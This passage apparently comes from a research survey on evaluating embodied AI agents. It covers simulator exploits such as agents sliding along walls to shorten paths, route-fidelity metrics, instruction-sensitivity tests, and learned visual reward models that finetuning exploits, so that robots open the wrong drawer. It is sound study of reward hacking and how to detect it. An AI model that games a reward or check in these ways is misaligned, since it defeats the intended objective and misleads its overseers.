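Kadian and colleagues compared the two sets of runs with a correlation coefficient across agents:

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score in simulation, $r_i$ is its score in reality, and the bars denote averages. A simulator that makes every agent look 20 points better than it is can still have a coefficient of 1, because only the differences between agents matter. With a coefficient near 0, a better score in simulation is no reason to expect a better robot.

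Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the coefficient was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The low coefficient for success is partly a ceiling effect, since simulation scores close to 100% leave little variation to correlate.

The team traced much of the problem to collisions. When an agent hit an obstacle, the simulator let it slide along the surface, as many video games do to make movement smoother. An agent touching a wall could keep pressing forward and slide round a corner. The simulator measured that step as a straight line from start to end, even if the line passed through the wall. The agents learned to use these shortcuts, and some of their paths had a measured length below that of the shortest possible path. A real robot can't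 do this, because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the same agents in simulation with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of noise in the agents' movements. Simulation matched reality best with sliding off and no noise, which raised the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of agents, SPL ranked five differently in simulation and reality, down from nine.

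These coefficients are imprecise. With nine agents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for a coefficient of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. The team also chose the best settings using the same nine agents, so the higher coefficients are probably too high. Each agent's real-world success rate comes from only 45 runs, and Batra and colleagues point out that nearly identical paths can get very different scores if one ends just inside the permitted radius and another just outside it. The sliding is visible in the agents' simulated paths, so the evidence for it does not depend on the coefficients.

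The effect of training with sliding is less clear. The three agents trained with sliding on averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained with it off. The three had also trained without movement noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, but they evidently didn't depend on sliding completely. In a larger set of simulated buildings, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for these three agents and 0.17 for the other six, so sliding had inflated the scores even of agents trained without it.

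All nine agents learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, so their behaviour shows exploitation of a simulator, not the effect of a gap in imitation data. Validation in new houses could not have exposed this exploitation, because the simulator allowed sliding there too. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Truong, Chernova and Batra, 2021) switched sliding off for this reason and ended any episode with more than 40 collisions.

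### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

An agent told to go through the kitchen to the bedroom can go through the living room instead and still succeed, because the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two routes. This rarely matters in the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset, a common source of route instructions, because every route it describes is the shortest path to the goal.

In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) built Room-for-Room (R4R), a dataset in which the described route differs from the shortest path to the goal. They joined pairs of R2R routes, along with their instructions, where one route ended near the start of the other. In R4R's unseen buildings, the described route averages 20.2 metres and the shortest path averages 10.1.

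They also proposed a measure of fidelity to the described route, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). For an agent's path $P$ and a reference path $R$, with lengths $L_P$ and $L_R$,

$$\mathrm{CLS}=\mathrm{PC}\cdot\mathrm{LS},\qquad \mathrm{PC}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}e^{-d(r,P)/d_{th}},$$

$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{\mathrm{PC}\,L_R}{\mathrm{PC}\,L_R+\left|\mathrm{PC}\,L_R-L_P\right|}.$$

Path coverage, PC, depends on the distance $d(r,P)$ from each reference point to the nearest point on the agent's path, scaled by the success radius $d_{th}$. The length score, LS, compares the agent's path length with the length expected for that coverage. For example, a described route of 20 metres might have five points, and the agent might take a 16-metre shortest path that passes through the first and last points but misses the others by 3, 6 and 3 metres. With a radius of 3 metres, PC is 0.57 and LS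 is 0.72, so CLS, their product, is 0.41, while SPL is 1 because the agent reached the goal by a shortest path.

#### Two rewards after the same kind of imitation

Jain and colleagues trained two agents with the same network design, first by behaviour cloning and then with a reward. They continued some cloning during the reward stage and gradually phased it out. The goal reward paid the agent for each metre it moved closer to the goal, plus 1 for success. The fidelity reward paid nothing until the end of the episode, then 1 for success plus the CLS score. They tested both agents with full instructions, with only the last five tokens (roughly words), and with no instructions. These are the results in unseen R4R buildings:

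| Agent | Instructions | Success | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | Full | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Goal reward | Last five tokens | 23.4% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Goal reward | None | 19.0% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| Fidelity reward | Full | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| Fidelity reward | Last five tokens | 18.9% | 5.6% | 25.3% |
| Fidelity reward | None | 15.5% | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| Random walk | None | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% |

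With full instructions, the goal-rewarded agent had the higher success rate and SPL, but its CLS was below that of a random walk. The agents were much closer on the original R2R routes, with success rates of 41.1% and 40.8% and CLS of 47.4% and 50.9%, so testing only on R2R would have given little reason to prefer either reward.

The fidelity-rewarded agent's higher CLS is weak evidence by itself that it follows instructions better, because CLS was part of its reward. The tests with missing instructions are more informative. With only the last five tokens of the instructions, the fidelity-rewarded agent lost 9.3 points of CLS, while the goal-rewarded agent's CLS did not change. The earlier part of the instructions was therefore not helping the goal-rewarded agent keep to the route. But its success rate fell, so it did use the language to find the goal.

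Some of the fidelity-rewarded agent's advantage did not come from reading instructions. It led by 14.2 points of CLS with full instructions and by 5.6 points with none. Without instructions, it also walked much less, averaging 22.8 metres compared with 34.0.

With full instructions, the goal-rewarded agent walked 32.5 metres on average, about three times the shortest path, so its low CLS doesn't mean that it took shortcuts either. When an agent walks farther than expected for its coverage, the CLS formula simplifies to $\mathrm{PC}^2 L_R/L_P$. Using the average lengths in this formula gives a coverage of about 57% for the goal-rewarded agent and 70% for the other. These rough estimates suggest that the two agents' routes differed less than their CLS scores did.

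The rewards differed in timing as well as content, because the agent received the goal reward along the way but the CLS reward only at the end. Jain and colleagues found no noticeable difference when they added intermediate CLS rewards, so timing may not matter much, but they did not test a goal reward given only at the end. They also didn't report how well the cloned policy followed routes before the reward stage, so it is unclear whether the goal reward weakened a skill the policy had learned from demonstrations or the policy never had that skill.

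#### The same conflict without a reward

Imitation can also teach an agent to prioritise reaching the goal over following the instructed route. In DAgger, researchers often define the expert's correction as the next step on the shortest path to the goal. If an agent told to go through the kitchen to the bedroom strays before reaching the kitchen, the correction may send it straight to the bedroom.

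In *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues (2021) instead directed the agent to the nearest waypoint on the described route. They trained both versions by behavioural cloning and DAgger, with no reward. In unseen validation buildings, the new corrections raised success from 29% to 35%, the share of waypoints visited from 41% to 47%, and a separate measure of similarity to the described path from 0.50 to 0.54.

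The gain in success did not carry over to the test set, where both versions scored 28%. The test server did not report route fidelity, so the evidence for better instruction following comes only from the validation results. R2R also limits how much of this improvement can appear, because the reference path differs clearly from the shortest path in only about 6% of episodes. On RxR, which has less direct routes, spacing waypoints one step apart raised the share visited from 27% to 33%, this time with cloning alone.

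If a reward-finetuned agent ignores the described route, it may therefore have learned to do so before it received any reward.

### Changing the instructions at a fork

An agent can also follow the described route without using the description. For example, it may continue along a corridor because that looks like the obvious way to go. *NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the instructions while keeping everything else the same.

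Sun and colleagues started with pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch and then separate at a fork. They replayed one route up to the fork to fix the model's history and view, then gave it two versions of the instructions, one at a time. Both versions described the completed part of the route in the same words, but one might end with a left turn and the other with going upstairs. Both branches were passable, and the researchers knew up to four correct next actions for each. They built 3,252 such tests from 1,648 pairs of routes.

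The simplest measure is how often a model produces the same actions under both versions. A more sensitive one compares probabilities. For branch $A$,

$$d_A=\frac{1}{N}\left[\log p(G_A\mid I_A)-\log p(G_A\mid I_B)\right],$$

where $G_A$ is the correct action sequence for that branch, $N$ is its number of tokens, and $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the two versions of the instructions. A positive value means that the matching instructions make the correct actions more likely. With $\bar d$ as the average over both branches and all tests, $e^{\bar d}$ is the typical factor by which they raise the probability of each token.

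Sun and colleagues tested four models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The success rates below are the published figures for unseen buildings in RxR-CE. The last column gives the share of tests in which the matching instructions raised the probability of the correct actions for both branches.

| Model | Success | Same actions under both versions | Probability factor $e^{\bar d}$ | Both branches favoured |
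|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 86% | 1.01 | 29% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32% | 2.31 | 80% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 31% | 1.44 | 73% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25% | 1.55 | 71% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate, but the instructions hardly affected its next few actions. The probabilities for both branches rose in 29% of its tests, close to the 25% expected if each rose or fell at random. StreamVLN and FutureNav had almost equal success rates, but the matching instructions affected StreamVLN's probabilities much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that higher success does not necessarily mean more faithful instruction following. Results from four models whose success rates differ by less than five points support that claim, but are not enough to show that success and faithfulness are generally unrelated.

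The test covers only four actions, so a model that turns a little later than the reference path could appear to ignore the instructions. The joined instructions may also read unnaturally. At least 73% of the tests use routes from the training data, while the success rates come from unseen buildings. A model could therefore score badly at the forks because it has memorised the original routes. StreamVLN shows some sign of such memorisation. It predicted the correct actions better with the original instructions than with the recombined ones, and the difference was about twice as large on training routes as on unseen ones.

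Sun and colleagues used the models as released. They did not compare reward-finetuned models with imitation-only ones, so their results can't show whether finetuning caused a weak response to instructions.

### A reward that makes searching costly

When an instruction names only an object, the agent has to search, and a common reward gives it little reason to learn how. Maksymets, Cartillier and colleagues (2021), in *THDA*, studied a dense reward that pays the agent for getting closer to the nearest target and charges it a small cost $c$ per step. If $D_t$ is the walking distance to the target after step $t$, these payments over $T$ steps add up to

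$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_{t-1}-D_t-c)=D_0-D_T-cT.$$

A robot that looks into the kitchen and comes back regains the reward it lost by walking away from the bed, but it is still penalised for the extra steps. Discounting already favours remembered routes, and this penalty favours them further.

The agents learned routes through the training houses. One agent with a colour and depth camera succeeded in 94% of training episodes but in at most 8% of validation episodes. In training houses, it walked almost directly to a toilet several rooms away, without searching or turning back.

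Maksymets and colleagues designed a reward for viewing new parts of the house until the agent sees the target, and only then for approaching it. They also removed visual information that could help the agent recognise a house, leaving only depth and the outline of the target. Finally, they pretrained the agent to find household objects they inserted at random places in the training houses. The first three rows of this table compare rewards with the same inputs, and each later row adds a change to the one above.

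| Training | Success in training houses | Success in validation houses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 95.7% | 10.2% |
| Success plus exploration throughout | 78.9% | 10.8% |
| Exploration until target seen | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| With less visual information | 79.2% | 20.0% |
| With pretraining on inserted objects | not reported | 28.4% |

The new reward added 4.3 points over the dense one, less than either of the later changes. Maksymets and colleagues note that the dense reward would not necessarily be a problem with unlimited training houses, because the agent could not memorise them all. When there are few houses, the dense reward encourages memorisation, so both the reward and the shortage of houses contributed to the poor validation results.

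These figures show a large gap between training and validation performance, but not whether validation performance later collapsed. For each row, the team chose the checkpoint with the best SPL separately for training and validation houses, which would hide a later fall. The agents also had no imitation stage, so the study is evidence about how rewards and training houses interact, not about what finetuning does to a cloned policy.

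### Measuring before and after finetuning

An audit can show that a good score doesn't mean what people took it to mean. For example, a real robot that stops at a wall is enough to show that a simulated shortcut is impossible. But to show that reward finetuning caused a fault, researchers need to measure the same behaviour in the imitation policy before and after finetuning. They also need a control policy that gets the same amount of further training with a different reward, because extra practice can change behaviour whatever the reward.

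Hong and colleagues finetuned their *SimpleVLN* models with a reward for success alone, so a team could run the fork test on each model before and after that stage. If success rose but the instructions had less effect at forks, finetuning would have weakened the model's use of language. A third version, finetuned from the same starting point with a reward for following the route, would help show whether rewarding only success was responsible.

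## Robot-arm experiments with learned rewards and imperfect verifiers

Luo and colleagues compared robot-arm policies before and after finetuning them on rewards from a learned model that scores camera images, and they included a control. After finetuning, the robots succeeded at their task more often but also acted on the wrong object more often.

### How a visual reward model scores an execution

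In simulation, a program can read how far a drawer has opened, but a real robot often has only its cameras. Many teams therefore use a visual reward model, a neural network that scores an execution from images of it and the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They find that the scores measure different things, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two executions is better.

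Training labels for progress often come from the order of the frames. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to compare two frames of one recording. For frame $i$ and a frame $\Delta t$ steps later, in a recording of $T$ frames, the label is

$$c=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}.$$

In a recording of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 takes half the remaining time and so counts as half the remaining progress. Pairs of frames in reverse order get negative labels. The formula assumes that every recording shows a successful, efficient execution, in which later frames are always closer to completion. Reinforcement learning with this model raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

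To make the model sensitive to the instruction, Zhai and colleagues gave 5% of the sampled pairs the description of a different task and labelled their progress as zero. But telling two tasks apart is much easier than telling which of two drawers the robot has opened. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. To reject a wrong object, it needs examples of that mistake or a reliable link between the instruction's words and the objects in the image. They add that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. Choosing among finished executions requires only ranking them correctly, while finetuning changes the policy in whatever way raises the score.

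Luo and colleagues mainly tested two reward models. Robometer (*Robometer*, 2026) receives eight frames spread over the execution, and they used its estimated probability of success at the last frame. RoboReward-8B (*RoboReward*, 2026) grades an execution from 1 to 5. According to *RoboReward*, reward models that were more accurate on a fixed set of recordings led to better results from reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots.

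### Opening the wrong drawer

The simulated robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and it has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An execution is a wrong-object failure if it fails this task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further.

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it into a short sequence of actions over several denoising steps. Luo and colleagues treated each denoising step as a decision and trained the whole denoising network with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 episodes, keeping the reward models frozen. They classified the outcomes using the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward models never received. In the control runs, they gave the same policy the same amount of training but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

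The imitation policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. No learned reward had played any part in its training. Finetuning changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
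| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The published recipe penalises the robot for every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress to the reward, and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer executions, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The last column includes runs in which the robot opened both drawers, which don't count as wrong-object failures because the task succeeded.

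Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the control runs. The team then added three more runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer training produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 11.6. Both groups used the same policy, drawer layout and training method, so the reward caused the difference.

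Both groups of policies ended about equally far from the imitation policy, at 2.46 nats per decision for Robometer and 2.33 for the control. With 75 decisions per episode, the totals are roughly 185 and 175 nats. These figures measure differences in the denoising steps and may overstate differences in the actions, but Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation at distances near this size.

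Whether this result counts as over-optimisation depends on how heavily the true objective penalises opening the wrong drawer. Robometer training raised success from 17.2% to 27.4%, which is an improvement if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than any other failure. But if one wrong drawer cancels out one success, the robot gained nothing from Robometer training, while the control still gained about 12 points.

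A second set of runs, from another starting policy and with a different drawer layout, gave a smaller effect. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. This test is less clean because the starting policy had already trained on both reward models, but Luo and colleagues could compare each test episode before and after finetuning. Across five runs, among episodes that had first failed in some way other than acting on the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 episodes went from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 went the other way. Training had mostly replaced aimless failures with purposeful executions, some of them on the wrong drawer.

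#### The same policies on a real robot

The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a real cabinet that matched the simulated one in scale and layout. Each row of this table covers 120 trials. The last row comes from later trials with a corrected reward, which is explained below.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
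| Finetuned with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Finetuned on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Finetuned with re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In the hardware trials, wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after Robometer training than after training on true completion, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The differences in success are less certain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer training, but this could be chance because the interval for the increase includes zero.

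### Why both usual checks passed

Before training, a team usually checks that the reward model separates successes from failures, then monitors whether success rises as training proceeds. Robometer would have passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the imitation policy's executions, Robometer reached 0.850. But between successes and wrong-object failures it reached only 0.539, and the overall figure hid this because wrong-object failures were a minority of the failures. If $S$ stands for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures and $N$ for other failures, then

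$$A_{\text{overall}}=\lambda A_{SW}+(1-\lambda)A_{SN},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so $\lambda$ was 0.17. With $A_{SN}$ at 0.914, the sum is $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914$, or 0.85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

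The success rate rose because most of the imitation policy's failed executions made little progress and scored very low. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all executions. The reweighting rule makes outcomes that score above the overall average more common, so successes and wrong-object failures both increased.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored executions with the instruction changed. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average score was below 0.02 for every outcome, so Robometer's scores do depend on the instruction. When it was to open the top drawer, executions that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores therefore reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but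 by a smaller margin, 4.91 compared with 4.83 on its five-point scale.

Success rose with RoboReward-8B, which is consistent with the claim that better offline accuracy leads to better reinforcement learning. But an accuracy figure that combines all types of failure can't show which types will become more common.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues can compute the average scores that explain the result before finetuning starts, so they use them as a check. They run the imitation policy once, label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the candidate reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with, training should make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos.

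On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome, so the comparison is with the average over all executions. The second task, stacking, needs a different comparison. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stands nearby. The imitation policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chooses a cube by position, so stacking the decoy is the direct alternative to stacking the target.

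Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube that started lower in the camera image, whichever cube that was. The check therefore predicted trouble when a near-red decoy started in the lower position, but not when the two cubes swapped places. It also predicted no trouble when training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored the blue decoy low in either position.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object average | Average to beat | Predicted | Wrong-object rate | Compared with true reward |
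|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | rise (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 points |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, other starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | rise (made afterwards) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
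| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | 0.67 | 0.55 | rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in upper position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in lower position | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | no rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held, including the seven that Luo and colleagues made before training. The decoy's position completely changed the result. With the decoy in the upper position, the same reward model removed every wrong stack and raised success to 88%.

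Nine correct predictions out of nine is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies used only three starting policies. The check also depends on choosing the right comparison. The average stacking score over all executions was about 0.3, so the drawer rule would have wrongly predicted a rise in two of the stacking studies. Luo and colleagues chose the comparison before training by examining how the policy picked its cubes, and a team with a new task would have to do the same.

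Reweighting the imitation policy's executions predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, and the actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs. For a reward from a task-success classifier, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise.

In both tasks, the imitation policy already acted on the wrong object before finetuning, and in stacking it had learned to do so from its demonstrations. These failures were therefore within the imitation policy's coverage. The reward made them more common, which didn't require the robot to enter unfamiliar states.

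### Scoring with the other objects put back

Optimising more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. In the runs from the second starting policy, these failures and the distance from the imitation policy rose at every checkpoint. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scores. After an execution ends, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, and render the frames again. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer unmoved, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

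Finetuning with these re-rendered images raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong stacks to 69%, re-rendering, which needs no labels, eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

Two controls help explain why it works. Rendering the final state a second time without moving anything back left 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 episodes, so the second rendering alone doesn't help. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. This rule was too strict because 85 of the imitation policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

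The method requires a simulator that can put objects back, although the resulting policy can then run on a real robot. It also removes only one kind of error. If Robometer gave a barely open middle drawer a full score, it would give the re-rendered images the same score. Tasks that require moving an unnamed object out of the way could also be a problem, since the images would show that object still in place.

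### Runs in which success fell

In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues found that optimising against a visual reward lowered success. They froze the denoising network and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences as the network's starting point. The selector can't create new behaviour, but it can learn to pick the highest-scoring sequences almost every time.

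The drawer task used Robometer, and the stacking task used LIV, an earlier model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction. These figures combine five drawer runs (224 test episodes in total) and four stacking runs with the blue decoy (256 in total).

| Task and selector | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, before training | 19% | 18% |
| Drawer, trained on Robometer | 7% | 83% |
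| Drawer, trained on true completion | 77% | 4% |
| Stacking, before training | 32% | 28% |
| Stacking, trained on LIV | 6% | 69% |
| Stacking, trained on true success | 88% | 7% |

The reward model's score rose in all nine runs. In one run on the drawer task, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and training on the true outcome shows that much better selectors were available. The result fits the theory that strong optimisation depends on the highest scores rather than the averages, because wrong-object failures received most of Robometer's very highest scores, including 13 of the top 16 among 20,992 executions from the second drawer layout.

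These nine runs come from the two combinations of task and reward where every run got worse, so they don't show how common the problem is. Across all the selector experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, but in none of six with LIV on the drawer task. The drawer runs also used a network that had already trained on learned rewards.

The evidence from full finetuning covers only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. Each policy performs a single task, so it is unclear how the same rewards would affect general-purpose robot policies.

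### Choosing among actions with a faulty verifier

A team can also optimise against a score without training the policy. In best-of-$N$ selection, a fixed policy proposes $N$ short sequences of actions, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one, then repeats the process. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the verifier makes known errors.

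Their policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a general model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. They ran it on 60 simulated cases that combine a manipulation task with safety constraints, such as not touching a person's hand. The verifier was a copy of the simulator that predicted the next five control steps and scored each candidate as

$$\hat R=0.5\,\hat S+0.5\,\hat T,$$

where $\hat S$ falls with each predicted safety violation and $\hat T$ measures predicted progress. Khattar and colleagues then added errors to the copy. In one version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The simulator in which the robot acted stayed accurate, so they could score every chosen action correctly as well.

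Averaged over the three kinds of error, going from one candidate to 75 improved the results:

| Selection | Completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

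In some groups of tasks, more candidates eventually made results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion in the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and with so many combinations of task, error and $N$, some falls would occur by chance. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the verifier's score for the chosen actions also fell, so this isn't the usual pattern of a rising proxy and a falling true score. In a handover task, the rate fell from 50% to 10%, but with only ten episodes at each point, this was a fall from five successes to one.

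Individual decisions provide stronger evidence. For each value of $N$, the team counted chosen actions that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a constraint in the accurate simulator. As $N$ increased from 5 to 75 candidates, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong, over nearly the same number of decisions. A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a dangerous action that the verifier misses, and rejecting every action with a predicted violation can't remove it.

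#### Softer selection and new weights

The robot can choose a candidate at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top one. At 75 candidates, the best settings improved safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% for noisy positions. No single setting was best in every case, and the team compared the settings on the test episodes, which biases the best results upwards. The weak-arm and strong-arm results exceed the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved by always taking the top candidate, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

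Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on safety and progress. In the tasks near people where performance had fallen, safe completion with the new weights rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. But weights fitted to a few tasks evidently don't transfer well to others. Over all 57 cases not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% for the strong arm. For the weak arm, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fit gave safety no weight, and violations rose slightly.

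The study involved no policy training, so it provides evidence about searching with a bad score but not about how finetuning would change the robot. The verifier errors were also artificial random noise, and a learned verifier's errors may resemble real progress much more closely.

### Planning with a reward learned from preferences

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested search with learned scores. At each step, its planner makes 256 noisy variations of the plan that a cloned policy would follow. It scores each one, averages them with weights proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$, where $\hat J$ is the score, and carries out the first action of the averaged plan. This is the exponential reweighting from the theory of finetuning, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but the planner reapplies it at every step. Search is hard when $\lambda$ is small and gentle when it is large.

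The scorer learned from pairs of short clips, each with a label for the better clip. For the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator to predict movements, so bad results came from the scorer or the planner itself. These are the true returns for opening a drawer, with the number of runs that succeeded:

| Method | 500 computer-generated labels | 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
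| Learned scorer, gentle search | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |

Hard search with the human labels reduced the cloned policy's return by 76%, even though the scorer matched 97% of the labels held out for testing. The cause was 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they used only the pairs that the person had decided, in their true order. People can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, but the planner has to rank 256 similar plans, and the labels contained little information about such small differences. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

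Held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a scorer will guide a search. The scorer trained on 500 computer-generated labels had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's own proposals. A scorer trained on camera images was almost as accurate, at 0.87, but hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

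#### How much search a scorer can support

Let $\Delta$ be the true gain from weighting the proposals unequally and $\hat\Delta$ the gain according to the scorer. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \hat\Delta-\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals and $\chi^2$ measures how far the weights are from equal. Their bound resembles the one that Laidlaw and colleagues derived for the places a policy visits, but it concerns the planner's choice at one moment.

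Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring of 256 plans makes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest is about three standard deviations above the average, so the guarantee disappears once the errors vary about a fifth as much as the scores do. Sampling more plans makes this worse, because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows like $\sqrt N$ and the top score grows much more slowly.

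Bakshi and Bose used the bound to set the strength of the search. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return, estimated the scorer's error from its disagreements with this ranking, and allowed only as much search as the estimate supported. On the drawer task, all 50 runs succeeded, with a return of 840 for computer-generated labels and 852 for human labels. The cloned policy returned 898 without a planner, so even the safest form of search made the result worse. On a real robot, a person would also have to rank the pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data did so, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the ranking had the same blind spots as the training labels. Correcting for the many ties raised this to 10 of 10.

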